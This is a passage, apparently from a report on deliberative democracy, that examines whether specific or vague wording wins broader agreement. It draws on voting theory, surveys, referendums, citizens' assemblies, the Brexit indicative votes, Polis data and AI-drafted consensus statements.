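Such a clause is a form of bargaining across issues, which economists have studied as vote trading. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) describes trades in which people give up influence on issues they care little about to gain influence on issues they care about a lot. The paper cautions that researchers have not fully settled whether such trades leave the whole group better off, and that people who must state their preferences have an incentive to misstate them to look like attractive partners. For example, a shop owner who knows that the organiser is looking for something to offer her has an incentive to exaggerate her opposition to £14.

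### How much support some option must have

An organiser will seldom know everyone's acceptable range. Berg, Norine and colleagues (2008), in *Voting in Agreeable Societies*, proved that much less information can still guarantee a certain level of support. They assume that the options lie along a line and that each voter accepts an unbroken stretch of it. A group is (*k*, *m*)-agreeable if any *m* of its members include at least *k* who accept some option in common. In such a group of *n* voters, at least one option has the approval of

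*n*(*k* − 1)/(*m* − 1)

voters or more.

The wage example has seven possible figures, and every voter accepts at least three of them. Any three voters therefore accept at least nine figures between them, counting repeats, so at least two of the three must have a figure in common. That makes the group (2, 3)-agreeable, and the bound is 100 × 1/2 = 50, compared with an actual maximum of 70.

The highest starting point of anyone's range is £14 and the lowest end point is £13, so every range must contain £13 or £14. If 100 people each accept at least one of two figures, one of the figures has at least 50 supporters.

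Knowing more about the voters gives a better bound. Any 62 of these 100 voters include at least 32 who share a figure, and a sharper version of the theorem then guarantees a figure that at least 70 accept. But someone who knew that much about the group could look up the best figure directly. The (2, 3) version is more useful because an organiser can check whether it applies from a rough idea of how flexible people are. Suppose each person's options are next to each other. If everyone accepts more than a third of the options, then some fully specified option has the support of at least half the voters. If every pair of voters has an option in common, then all of them accept the same option.

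The result depends heavily on each person accepting a single unbroken range. Someone might accept £12, which small firms could absorb, or £17, which would replace in-work benefits, and reject everything in between. Klawe and colleagues studied voters who each accept two separate ranges (*Double-Interval Societies*, 2013). They describe a family of large groups in which every pair of voters shares an option they both accept, yet only about 35 to 39% of voters accept the most popular option.

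The guarantee also weakens as a statement settles more issues. Suppose that each voter has a separate acceptable range on each of *d* issues, and that any three voters include two who could agree on every issue. *On (2,3)-agreeable Box Societies* (2009) proves that at least 1/(2*d*) of the voters then approve of some combination of positions. This is half the voters for one issue, a quarter for two and a sixth for three. Berg and colleagues report a two-issue example in which the best combination gets 3/8 of the voters, so the true guarantee for two issues is between 1/4 and 3/8.

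These results are lower bounds on support, and actual support may be far higher. They assume that each person has a separate acceptable range for each issue, so they do not cover compensating clauses, as when a person accepts £14 only with tax relief. With more than one issue, the guarantee holds only if the drafter may write any combination, so an organiser with three finished drafts cannot rely on it. None of the results sets a lower bound on the group minimum, which was zero in the wage example even though 70 people agreed.

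### Why candidates stay vague

Economists and political scientists have long asked why election candidates avoid specifics. In *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972), Shepsle treated a vague platform as a lottery over possible policies and found that its appeal depends on voters' attitude to risk.

Suppose someone's ideal minimum wage is £12. One statement sets the wage at £14. Another leaves it open, and this person thinks the wage is equally likely to end up at £12 or £16, an average of £14. Which statement they prefer depends on how their dissatisfaction grows with distance from £12.

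| Dissatisfaction grows with... | Fixed £14 | £12 or £16, equally likely | This person prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| the distance (risk-neutral) | 2 | 2 | neither |
| the square of the distance (risk-averse) | 4 | 8 | the fixed figure |
| the square root of the distance (risk-seeking) | 1.4 | 1 | the open wording |

If every voter is risk-averse, a majority will always prefer the median voter's favourite policy to a vague platform, which is in effect a lottery over policies. Each voter likes the lottery no better than getting its average policy for certain. A majority prefers the median voter's favourite to any other fixed policy, so that majority also prefers it to the lottery. A challenger with a vague platform can win only if enough voters near the middle like to gamble.

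Aragones and Postlewaite (1999) found that explanation weak and offered another in *Ambiguity in Election Games*. In their example, a country must choose its capital from three equally large cities, A, B and C. People strongly prefer their own city and are nearly indifferent between the other two. If one candidate commits to A, a rival can win two-thirds of the vote by ruling out A and leaving B and C open.

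If each voter's first choice is worth 1, the middle choice *x* and the last choice 0, a resident of B who ranks A second gets *x* from the first candidate. The second, vague candidate gives her an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth ½, so she prefers that candidate whenever *x* is below ½. She need not enjoy risk to do so, because there is no city halfway between B and C that a candidate could offer her instead. Sivapragassam (2026), in *A note on strategic ambiguity and coalition structure in electoral competition*, found that one of the model's conditions does not guarantee a winning strategy, although Aragones and Postlewaite thought it did. The example does not rely on that condition.

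In the same example, suppose *x* is close to 0 and people approve any statement worth at least 0.3 to them. If everyone thinks the three cities are equally likely to be chosen, "The capital should be A, B or C" is worth about a third to each person, so all approve. A statement that names one city gets a third of the votes. Total satisfaction is about the same in both cases, but the open wording spreads it evenly enough that everyone reaches the threshold. When people want one thing intensely and no halfway option exists, as here, adding detail can lose a lot of support even though everyone understands what the wording means.

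Competition limits the effect. In the same model, no vague platform can beat a policy that most voters rank first, and adding more candidates removes the incentive to be vague. So when participants choose between drafts, a bland one may do well mainly because nobody offered a good specific alternative.

Vagueness can also win over risk-averse voters if each expects the outcome to go their way. *On political ambiguity and anti-median platforms* (Tolvanen, 2024) models a candidate who promises to depart from the median policy but does not say in which direction. Voters on each side think the candidate probably shares their views, so both sides prefer the candidate to a known centrist. In the wage example, the low bloc would expect £12 from "between £11 and £17", the high bloc would expect £16, and both would approve. Whoever sets the wage will then disappoint at least one bloc. Tolvanen's example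 is the Austrian party FPÖ, which won almost 27% of the vote in 1999, had to take positions on economic policy once in government, and fell to 10% in 2002.

Voters may have good reason to want some things left open. In *Electoral ambiguity and political representation*, Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton (2017) model a platform as a set of policies, much like a permitted set, and assume that politicians learn something relevant after the election. Slides on the same model, *Ambiguity and Representation*, give the example of Barack Obama's 2008 pledge not to raise taxes on any family earning under $250,000, which ruled out some policies but left many others open. Voters in the model benefit from such discretion up to a point that depends on how far the politician's aims differ from theirs, but the winning platform usually leaves more open than is good for them.

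In the model, the more moderate candidate tends to win, with an overly vague platform, so vagueness is correlated with winning but does not cause it. Popular consensus statements may likewise be both vague and moderate, and people may be voting for them because they are moderate.

### What an organiser has to find out

Election models only partly apply to consensus statements. Voters in an election choose between two candidates, but Polis participants judge each statement separately and can approve as many as they like. The winning candidate also carries out the policy, whereas a consensus statement usually goes to a ministry or council that did not help write it.

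All of these models also assume that voters can work out what a text permits. Siler and colleagues proved that this can be very hard when clauses interact. Even deciding whether the best permitted outcome reaches a given level of satisfaction is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. People also read more into a text than its literal meaning. When the satirical candidate Vermin Supreme promised every American a free pony, listeners assumed he meant only one each, although giving them two would not have broken the promise. The set of outcomes that a voter thinks a text permits may therefore be much smaller than the set it literally permits.

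An organiser first needs to know the range of figures each person would accept, including any gaps in it. If a poll recorded only favourites, the organiser would see 100 people scattered between £11 and £17, but not that 70 of them would accept £14.

Two further answers give a good indication of how people read open wording: whether they approve the open statement, and what they expect to happen if the group adopts it. Suppose someone accepts only £12 to £15. If she approves "between £11 and £17" while expecting £11, she is reading it generously. If she rejects it while expecting £13, she is suspicious. The other two combinations fit a forecasting voter, but do not rule out a generous or a suspicious one.

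The effect of an added detail on support is hard to predict. Dong and colleagues' data show no link between ambiguity and broad support, which is some evidence against a population of generous voters, although a general statement need not be ambiguous. Voters' attitudes to risk are also hard to predict. In survey experiments, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) found that vague candidates did not repel voters on average. Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, found the same when voters knew the range of possible positions and the odds, but not when these were unknown.

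For a statement with several clauses, the organiser also has to learn which objections would make someone reject the whole statement and which are mild dislikes, whether the same people object to different clauses, and which opinion groups they belong to. Asking "Would you still approve the whole statement if it included this?" is more informative than asking whether people like the clause.

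## When concrete wording has split a majority

Political theorists of the 1950s often assumed that a democracy needs near-unanimous agreement on its basic principles. In *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) checked whether American voters agreed that much by interviewing a random 1% of registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. The interviewers read out five general statements, including "Democracy is the best form of government" and "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions". Agreement ranged from 94.7% to 98.0%.

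The same people also judged ten applications of these principles, and none got the same answer from 90% of them. On six, voters in both cities split more evenly than 75 to 25. These six included whether a Communist should be allowed to make a speech in the city, whether someone should be allowed to speak there against churches and religion, and whether a doctors' association had a right to organise its members to vote as a bloc.

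One application did attract broad support. More than three-quarters of voters in each city agreed that only taxpayers should vote in city referendums on tax-funded projects. This contradicted a principle that almost all of them had endorsed, that "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy." If an official had relied on that endorsement to let non-taxpayers vote in these referendums, a large majority would have opposed the change.

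Later surveys found similar gaps. In *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (1964), McClosky reported that about 89% of the general public believed in free speech for all, whatever their views, but about half agreed that a book with wrong political views does not deserve to be published. Politically active Americans also supported specific applications much less than the abstract principles, according to *The original democracy scale and its re-application*, a set of lecture slides on this research. In June 2024, Mchangama and Geer asked 1,000 Americans questions from a 1939 poll. In both years, the vast majority agreed that democracy requires freedom of speech, but only about half agreed that anybody should be allowed to speak on any subject at any time.

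### What the surveys measured

Three of Prothro and Grigg's applications were about equally specific but got quite different results because the subject of the speech differed, although these surveys are often cited as proof that people agree until someone mentions details. Each application concerned one person who wanted to make a speech in the city. When the speaker favoured government ownership of the railroads and big industries, more than three-quarters of voters in both cities would have allowed the speech. When the speaker opposed religion or supported Communism, voters were much more evenly divided.

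Half of the ten applications concerned Communists or Black candidates for mayor, at a time when hostility to both was widespread. Prothro and Grigg inferred that people who would deny a Communist free speech were expressing a view of Communism, since the same people endorsed free speech in general. A list about librarians and shopkeepers would presumably have produced far more agreement.

These surveys also differ logically from graded versions. "Raise the minimum wage to £15" implies "Raise the minimum wage", so a person can consistently accept the second and reject the first. In the surveys, the broad principle implies the specific application. If every minority may criticise the majority, then Communists may. Taken literally, the principle commits people to more than the application does, so it should be harder to accept. It won more votes because people read it with unstated exceptions,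 or pictured a typical minority rather than one they disliked. The surveys are good evidence that support for a broad principle does not carry over to its applications, but much weaker evidence that adding a figure or a date to a proposal loses votes.

Respondents also split over "Anybody should be allowed to speak on any subject at any time". It mentions nothing concrete, but half rejected it because it rules out every restriction on speech. The Fulcrum reports a survey in which 81% of Americans said that freedom of speech should be protected "at all costs", while most also said that some speech is harmful enough to need limits. Those two answers conflict. The outlet also cites as inconsistent that almost two-thirds agreed that free speech does not mean protection from consequences, but this example is weaker because someone who opposes all censorship could agree with that.

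The form of the questions probably also widened the gap. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. Agreeing with any of Prothro and Grigg's five principles counted as the democratic answer, but on six of the ten applications the democratic answer was to disagree. Habitual agreement would raise the share of democratic answers on the principles and lower it on those six applications. It cannot explain the whole gap, because voters also divided over the speeches against religion and for Communism, where agreeing was the democratic answer.

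Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, went further and called both questionnaires carelessly constructed and tied to a narrow conception of democracy. Prothro and Grigg had anticipated part of this criticism by conceding that respondents interpreted the questions differently, but they defended the logical link between each principle and its applications.

They also warned against using survey answers to predict behaviour. In Tallahassee, 42.0% of respondents said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, yet a Black candidate had done so a few months earlier and white residents had not tried to obstruct the campaign. People may vote against a specific statement without resisting it in practice, or vote for a general one without helping to carry it out.

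### The Australian republic

Australia's debate about replacing the Queen as head of state gives a cleaner comparison, because the specific proposal was a version of the general one. In February 1998, a Constitutional Convention of 152 delegates voted 89 to 52, with 11 abstentions, that Australia should in principle become a republic. The delegates then chose between no change and a republic in which a two-thirds majority of the federal parliament would appoint the president. Support fell to 73, with 57 against and 22 abstaining.

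Support among the same people fell from 59% for the aim to 48% for a specified version of it. That version still had more supporters than opponents, and the Convention sent it to a referendum.

Public support was also higher for a republic in general than for the Convention's model. In 1998 about two-thirds of respondents to the Australian Election Study, a long-running academic survey, preferred a republic to keeping the Queen. In the referendum on 6 November 1999, 45.1% of voters said Yes to the Convention's model. The proposal needed a national majority and majorities in at least four of the six states, and it lost in all six.

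Specifying the form of republic may not explain all of the drop of about 20 percentage points between the survey and the referendum, because the two differed in other ways. The survey asked for a preference and had no consequences, while the referendum followed months of campaigning by both sides and could have changed the constitution. Some people who mildly favoured a republic may have decided that the change was not worth the trouble. This caveat applies less to the Convention's figures, because its delegates had already spent two weeks on the subject.

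The content of the model mattered. Polls regularly found that voters who wanted a republic preferred to elect the president themselves. Under the model, politicians would choose the president, and the ballot question included this detail. Prominent supporters of direct election campaigned for a No vote alongside monarchists, who opposed any republic.

This alliance could win without agreeing on an alternative because the ballot offered only one kind of republic. Direct-electionists and monarchists cast the same No vote for opposite reasons. Rejecting the model also kept the monarchy, so direct-electionists had a reason to vote No only if they expected another chance later or thought an appointed president worse than a queen. As of 2026, Australia has not held a second referendum on becoming a republic.

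Nobody knows whether a proposal for a directly elected president would have done better. Some republicans feared that such a president would rival the prime minister, and they might have voted No. The referendum shows that one specific version lost some supporters of the general aim, but not that every specific version would have lost as many.

### The Irish Citizens' Assembly

The Irish Citizens' Assembly voted on a much longer series of details. A polling company had recruited its 99 members to reflect the adult population. They spent five weekends on abortion and voted by secret ballot in April 2017. At that time the Irish constitution gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, and abortion was lawful only to save her life.

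On the first ballot, 87% of members voted against keeping this provision as it was. They were more evenly divided over how to change it, with 56% wanting to replace or amend it and 44% wanting to delete it. On the next ballot, 57% wanted the new text to let parliament legislate on abortion, and 43% wanted the constitution to address the matter directly.

Those two ballots forced a choice between alternatives, so no option could keep the whole 87% majority. A member who voted to amend the provision might have been nearly as happy to delete it. The results measure which option members preferred, not how many would have accepted each.

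The final ballot was more informative because members considered each possible ground for abortion separately. For some of these grounds, the table gives the share of members who would have made abortion lawful, with or without a time limit.

| Ground | Share of members in favour |
|---|---|
| Real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life | 99% |
| Pregnancy resulting from rape | 89% |
| Foetal abnormality likely to cause death before or soon after birth | 89% |
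| Foetal abnormality not likely to cause death | 80% |
| Socio-economic reasons | 72% |
| No restriction as to reasons | 64% |

Support fell by 35 percentage points from the first row to the last because each row required members to accept abortion in circumstances that more of them objected to. The wording did not become more specific from row to row. If anything, the first row is the most precise and the last is the simplest. A drafter who had started with the last row and added restrictions would have seen support rise with each one.

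Members who would allow abortion without restriction as to reasons were split on the time limit: 48% chose 12 weeks, 44% chose 22 weeks, and 8% wanted no limit. No option had a majority. But the limits are nested, because a law that allows abortion up to 22 weeks also allows it up to 12. Members who wanted more than 12 weeks would probably accept a 12-week law over a ban. If all of them would, a 12-week law would keep the support of the whole 64%. A 22-week law would have the support of only about a third of the Assembly if those who chose 12 weeks refused to go further.

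The next stage also kept the details out of the constitution but made them public. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved a text saying that the law may provide for the regulation of termination of pregnancy. The government had already published the outline of a bill that would allow abortion for any reason up to 12 weeks. The vote did not measure how many people would have preferred only the general text or only the specific plan, but publishing the 12-week limit did not prevent a majority of nearly two-thirds.

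### The indicative votes on Brexit

The British House of Commons voted to begin leaving the European Union but later rejected specific terms for doing so. In the 2016 referendum, 51.9% of voters had chosen to leave without having to say on what terms. In February 2017, MPs voted 498 to 114 to give a second reading to the bill authorising the government to begin the exit process. In January 2019, they rejected the government's withdrawal agreement by 432 to 202.

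Two weeks later, MPs passed two motions that left the alternative open. They voted 318 to 310 to reject leaving without an agreement, and 317 to 301 to call for unspecified "alternative arrangements" to replace the backstop, a part of the agreement meant to avoid a hard border in Ireland. The second motion won support from MPs who had incompatible arrangements in mind, or none, and the European Union refused to reopen the agreement on that basis.

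On 27 March 2019 MPs voted on eight options at once, marking Aye or No to each on a paper ballot. They could support as many as they liked. None of the options won a majority. MPs rejected leaving without a deal by 400 votes to 160, while a customs union, which would have removed tariffs between the two sides, lost by fewer than ten votes. On 1 April they voted on four options, with these results:

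| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent customs union with the EU | 273 | 276 |
| "Common Market 2.0", with membership of the single market and a customs arrangement | 261 | 282 |
| A public vote to confirm any deal | 280 | 292 |
| Steps to prevent an exit without a deal, including cancelling Brexit if necessary | 191 | 292 |

Competing specific proposals divide support when few people accept more than one of them, and this explains part of the outcome. Some MPs who wanted a second referendum would not vote for a customs union, because an agreed form of Brexit made a referendum less likely. Others wanted a closer relationship than a customs union alone would bring. Even when a ballot lets people approve several options, they can still vote only for their favourite.

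MPs could reject an acceptable compromise in the hope of getting a better option, because they knew on 27 March that a second round would probably follow and that the votes did not bind the government. These incentives are important because the result was so close. If two MPs had switched from No to Aye, the customs union would have passed by 275 to 274. More than 80 MPs did not vote on it, including Cabinet ministers, who abstained.

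Of the proposals in the first two rows, Common Market 2.0 specified more about the future relationship and got 12 fewer votes. It added membership of the single market, which requires the free movement of workers, and many MPs had promised to end free movement. An equally detailed addition on another subject might have lost fewer votes, or gained some, so the gap may not be due to the extra detail itself.

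Specificity also doesn't explain all these defeats. The proposal for a public vote concerned procedure and did not set the terms of Brexit. Supporters of several different outcomes could hope to win such a vote, yet the proposal lost by 12. The Commons majority for "alternative arrangements" was only 16. In a house this evenly divided, a small change in content or attendance could defeat a general motion as easily as a specific one.

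### Experiments that vary vagueness

In real votes, wording, content and procedure all change together, but an experiment can change the wording alone. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, did this with 1,001 American adults in August 2007. Respondents first placed themselves on a seven-point scale, from a large increase to a large decrease in government spending on services such as health and education. They then chose between two fictional candidates, one who took a single position on the scale and one whose statement covered three, for instance by saying that the government should increase services without saying by how much.

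The researchers assigned the candidates' positions at random, and half the respondents saw party labels. The table shows how often respondents chose the vague candidate.

| Comparison | No party labels | With party labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precise candidate at the midpoint of the vague candidate's range | 32% | 50% |
| Respondent halfway between the precise candidate and the midpoint of the vague range | 64% | 62% |
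| Average over all comparisons | 50% | 50% |

The first row comes closest to a test of graded versions. One candidate would "increase services" and the other would increase them by a medium amount, which the first candidate's promise also permits. Without party labels, respondents preferred the precise version by about two to one, the opposite of what the pessimistic view predicts. Tomz and Van Houweling caution that when two candidates differ only in vagueness, respondents may take the description as a criticism of the vague one.

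The specific position in that comparison was also moderate, because it was the middle of the range. A candidate who promised a large increase would have been just as precise, but further from anyone who wanted a small one. The experiment keeps the average position the same to isolate the effect of vagueness. Drafters rarely do this, and when they add a figure, they often choose the one their own side wants.

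In the second row, the respondent might want to keep services the same while one candidate promises an unspecified increase and the other a medium decrease. Most respondents chose the vague candidate. They may have hoped for a small increase, which would be close to what they wanted. People in the middle of a dispute may therefore prefer vague wording when the only alternative is a firm commitment in the other direction.

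Tomz and Van Houweling also tested the same people twice, replacing a vague candidate with a precise one at the midpoint of the vague range. Without party labels, 39 of the 207 people who could have moved towards the vague candidate did so, as did 35 of the 275 who could have moved away. The vague candidate's net gain was 0.8% of the vote, indistinguishable from zero, but 74 of the 482 choices (15%) changed with the wording. An organiser who looked only at totals would have missed nearly all of this movement, and could have chosen between two equally approved drafts without seeing that they had different supporters.

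Party labels led respondents to guess that a vague candidate from their own party stood about a third of a scale step closer to them than the midpoint of the range. They showed no clear tendency to place vague candidates from the opposing party farther away than the midpoint. Vagueness therefore raised support among a candidate's own party by 5.3 percentage points and made no net difference among members of the other party. These figures rest on few people, since only 14 respondents were in a position to return to their own party's candidate, and seven did.

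The name of whoever drafted a consensus statement or will carry it out is the equivalent of a party label. If a trusted minister sponsors "Raise the minimum wage", the minister's supporters may assume a figure they like. They would not do that for the same wording from an unknown committee, and a version that states a figure might then do better.

Some people seem to value openness for its own sake. A quarter of respondents chose a vague candidate with no party label over a precise one who held exactly their own position, so the vague candidate could not have offered them a better policy. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that such voters may see a broad position as a sign of flexibility. Careless answers may account for part of that quarter, since the researchers' earlier work found an error rate of about 15%.

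A newer experiment, Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None*, found less benefit from vagueness. It used a real candidate, Kamala Harris, whose position on healthcare was unclear during the contest for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. Ambiguity gave her little or no advantage over two leading rivals. Among some respondents it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren, and it also lowered her favourability relative to Donald Trump. Real candidates have reputations, so respondents may have been reacting to apparent evasion as well as to an unclear policy.

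Tiemann, who set out to replicate and extend the 2009 experiments, argues that treating a vague candidate as a gamble with known odds does not describe real elections well enough. The same objection applies to a vote on "Wages should be fair", which gives people neither a range nor odds. Tomz and Van Houweling showed people a range of three out of seven positions for each vague candidate, so their results apply better to "between £13 and £15" than to a platitude.

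None of these experiments found that precision alone drives away many voters. The average effects are far smaller than the 11-point drop at the Australian Convention, so most of that drop probably came from the choice of model. However, the experiments asked people to choose between two candidates, and participants who vote on one statement at a time may react differently.

### Finding the cause in one's own votes

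An organiser who sees support fall after adding a detail needs the individual votes, because the totals may not show why. Suppose 200 people vote on three statements. "Raise the minimum wage" gets 160 approvals, "Raise it to £15" gets 90 and "Raise it to £13" gets 85. Everyone who approves either figure also approves the general statement.

The same totals, 160 approvals for a rise and 90 and 85 for the two specific figures, can come from different patterns of support. If 150 people approve at least one of the figures, nearly all the supporters of a rise accept some specific version but disagree about which. If only 95 people do, 65 supporters of a rise reject both figures. They may want a third figure, or they may have approved the general wording without wanting any substantial rise.

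The following checks help to separate the possible causes:

1. **Is the specific statement a version of the general one?** Everything it permits should also fit the general wording. If it is an application of a broad principle, or brings in a new subject, the fall in support does not measure the cost of detail.
2. **Did the same people vote on both?** On Polis, most participants see only some of the statements. Compare the votes of those who judged both wordings, and count passes separately from disagreements.
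3. **How did other versions with the same amount of detail do?** If £13 keeps most of the support and £15 loses it, the figure is the problem. If every figure loses about the same people, they may object to any firm commitment, or to any rise large enough to matter.
4. **What else did the lost supporters approve?** If most of them approve a rival version, support has split. Calculate the share of people who approve at least one version, as in the example above.
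5. **Which opinion groups did they come from?** A loss concentrated in one group suggests that the detail harms that group or goes against its views. A loss spread evenly over all groups is more likely to come from confusing wording or a general dislike of commitment.
6. **Could people approve several versions, and did they have a reason not to?** A ballot that allows only one choice splits support by design. Even with approval voting, people may reject an acceptable version if they expect another round or think that a defeat will help their favourite.
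7. **What would happen if the statement lost?** When a No vote preserves the current situation, people who want no change and people who want a different change will vote together. Ask No voters which of the two they want.
8. **Did the form of the question change along with the detail?** Reversed wording, a newly named sponsor or a move from an opinion poll to a binding vote can each shift support without any change in specificity.

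If these checks leave more than one explanation, the organiser can run a small experiment, showing each participant at random the general wording, a version with a moderate figure, or a version with a contested figure, and keeping everything else the same. If the moderate figure gets as much support as the general wording and the contested figure gets less, the group objects to the contested figure, not to including a figure. If both figures lose about the same amount of support, a fourth version with a range, such as "between £13 and £15", can show whether people want room for adjustment or no commitment at all.

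## When specific statements have won broad agreement

If ambiguous wording generally widened agreement, the most ambiguous statements in a consultation would tend to have the highest group minimums. Dong and colleagues looked for this pattern in four public Polis conversations. One, from 2015, was about how Taiwan should regulate Uber. The other three were run in 2022 by the Klimarat, a citizens' assembly on climate policy, which asked the Austrian public about consumption, housing and energy.

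### Ambiguous statements on Polis

Thirty simulated raters scored each statement's ambiguity with the DELTA method. The researchers left out texts that made no proposal, such as "I have used Uber to hail a ride". Polis divided the voters in each conversation into two opinion groups. Few people see statements posted late in a conversation, so the main comparison covered only statements to which at least 20% of each group had responded. The researchers then repeated the comparison with stricter and looser cutoffs.

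| Conversation | Statements in the main comparison | Rank correlation between ambiguity and group minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | 63 | Between −0.30 and +0.16 depending on the cutoff, never distinguishable from zero |
| Consumption | 126 | In the same range, never distinguishable from zero |
| Housing | 91 | About −0.15 with no cutoff, no stable link otherwise |
| Energy | 133 | Negative at every cutoff, and clearly so (−0.14 to −0.30) at cutoffs from 10% to 40% |

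No conversation had a stable positive link. In the energy conversation, clearer statements tended to have higher group minimums, but a correlation of −0.30 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in ranks. Dong and colleagues call this result only suggestive because it appeared in one of four conversations and was weaker with raw scores than with ranks.

The agreement rates excluded passes, so someone who passed because a statement was unclear did not lower its score. If anything, this should have favoured ambiguous statements, but they scored no higher than clear ones.

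### Weaker support for ambiguous drafts

Unlike Polis votes, the Habermas Machine data show how strongly people agreed. In April and May 2023, groups of about five members of an online citizens' assembly in the UK discussed questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage. They rated the machine's statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Dong and colleagues took the best-ranked first draft and the best-ranked revision from each discussion that began with at least one member on each side of the question. This gave them 1,706 ratings from 203 discussions.

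As statements became more ambiguous, the share of "strongly agree" ratings fell substantially, while "slightly agree" and neutral ratings together rose by about the same amount. The share of people who disagreed changed only modestly, so the more ambiguous statements had less enthusiastic supporters and did not win over opponents.

Counting only approvals would miss part of this effect, since "strongly agree" and "slightly agree" both count as a yes. Two drafts could each get 80% approval even though far fewer people would defend one of them when a ministry starts to implement it.

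All the statements in this analysis had beaten other drafts in a ranking. Drafts that people found too vague or too prescriptive had probably lost, so the result describes differences among fairly successful statements.

### How far these results go

Both analyses are correlational. Nobody rewrote a statement to make it clearer and put both versions to a vote, so other differences between the statements could be hiding an effect. Careless writing could make a statement both confusing and unpopular, which would hide any advantage of ambiguity. Extreme demands could have the opposite effect, because a statement like "Ban Uber today" is clear but divisive.

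The simulated raters also add noise. On campus speech, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.48 with people's. If they were no more accurate here and their errors were random, a true correlation of 0.4 between ambiguity and the group minimum would appear as about 0.2. With 63 statements, a correlation of 0.2 could easily arise by chance, so the Uber data can't rule out a moderate benefit from ambiguity. But a large and general benefit is unlikely, because the four conversations showed no stable positive link.

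The results are weaker evidence about specificity. The data could look the same if clear but general statements, such as the one allowing any minimum wage from £12 to £20, were the most popular. Platitudes tend to score as ambiguous, so the findings are evidence against using one as the safe choice, but they do not show that a statement can add a figure or a date without losing support.

### The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

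Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, the Alliance for Middle East Peace brought Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders into a series of online dialogues. Konya and colleagues describe how the organisers divided them into three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. About 100 people took part in the first stage, in which each group held its own dialogue. Israeli Jews went first because the first group would have no reassuring results from the others to read, and the organisers thought the group with more power should take that risk.

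The separate dialogues asked people for their values, their hopes and their "red lines", meaning acts that would make further talks impossible. Participants named lines they would not cross themselves and lines the other side must not cross. Some of these matched across the two sides. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had said they would not talk about deporting Palestinians.

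One Israeli red line was justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed the results, some worried that this red line would stop people from explaining why the attack had happened. The group agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, not analysing its causes. This more precise definition made the red line easier to accept because it excluded the interpretation that had worried some reviewers.

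About 120 people from all three groups then joined a dialogue in Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic and English. The organisers had chosen the topics based on what the Alliance could use afterwards. They asked participants for demands to world leaders because the Alliance lobbies governments, and for messages to people in the region because its members run public campaigns.

The organisers took the answers with high estimated agreement on all sides and added others using the method behind Community Notes on X, which identifies support that people's usual alignments do not explain. Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series drafted the statements from these answers, keeping participants' phrases where possible. In the final vote, participants judged each statement and also ranked the statements. The priority score in the table gives each of the three groups equal weight, and is 1 if everybody ranks a statement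 first and 0.5 if everybody ranks it second.

| Statement | Group minimum | Priority score |
|---|---|---|
| **Demands to world leaders** | | |
| An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 0.88 |
| Recognize both sides' trauma | 90% | 0.27 |
| Create an international fund to build foundations for a comprehensive solution | 93% | 0.33 |
| Include civil society and NGOs in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 0.29 |
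| Create a globalized coalition to assist Gaza's reconstruction | 93% | 0.31 |
| **Messages to people in the region** | | |
| We all must condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 0.50 |
| We must all demand the end of occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 0.47 |
| We must pressure governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | 92% | 0.49 |
| We all must recognize the right of self-determination for both peoples | 96% | 0.43 |
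| We must create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 0.20 |

The ceasefire demand is the most concrete of the five addressed to world leaders. It rules out continued fighting, a delay and a partial release of hostages, though it does not specify whether the ceasefire or the hostage release comes first, or how long the ceasefire must last. The demands for a fund and a coalition each call for a new institution without specifying how much money it would have, who would belong to it or who would run it. "Recognize both sides' trauma" is the least definite demand, and it had the lowest group minimum of the five.

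That ordering does not mean much, because the lowest and highest minimums in this list are only four percentage points apart. The study does not give group sizes, but in a group of 40, one person's vote would change the result by 2.5 points. It is safer to conclude that the concrete demands did about as well as the general one.

The rankings separate the demands much more clearly than approval does. The ceasefire and hostage release had a priority score of 0.88, which is possible only if at least three-quarters of participants, averaged over the three groups, ranked that demand first. The other four demands had nearly the same level of approval but mattered far less to participants.

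The messages to people in the region fit the pessimistic view better. The lowest approval in any group was 96% for the right of self-determination and 84% for an end to occupation and settlement expansion, which rules out more of what governments were doing. However, the second message also raises one of the most contested subjects in the conflict, so detail alone may not explain the 12-point gap. The organisers still had a fairly specific political demand that at least 84% of every group approved.

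Konya and colleagues published only the joint statements that the group intended for outsiders. All ten had passed a filter for broad agreement before the final vote. The list therefore shows that specific statements can win broad agreement, but not how many concrete proposals failed before that vote.

The participants were also unusual in that they had volunteered and all already worked for peace in civil society organisations. Konya and colleagues warn against treating the results as the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general. People who share a goal and trust the organisation that will deliver their message may accept details that a random sample of the two populations would reject.

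### Taiwan's conditions for Uber

Taiwan's Uber consultation included people with directly opposed interests. It was the first test of vTaiwan, which the Computational Democracy Project describes as an open process for bringing citizens and government together over digital legislation. Participants considered whether UberX, a service in which people drove passengers in private cars, should follow the same laws as taxis and rental cars. On its *UberX 自用車載客* page, vTaiwan instructed them to begin each statement with "I feel" and to put separate points in separate statements.

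Some of the early statements were specific and divisive, such as one that Taipei's city government should cancel Uber's company registration. According to *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, a week later the group opposed to Uber had moderated its position and wanted the transport ministry to act against unlicensed passenger vehicles. Polis displayed how much support each statement had in the other groups, which encouraged people to write proposals that both sides could support. One of these was that the government should use the opportunity to make the taxi industry improve its management and quality.

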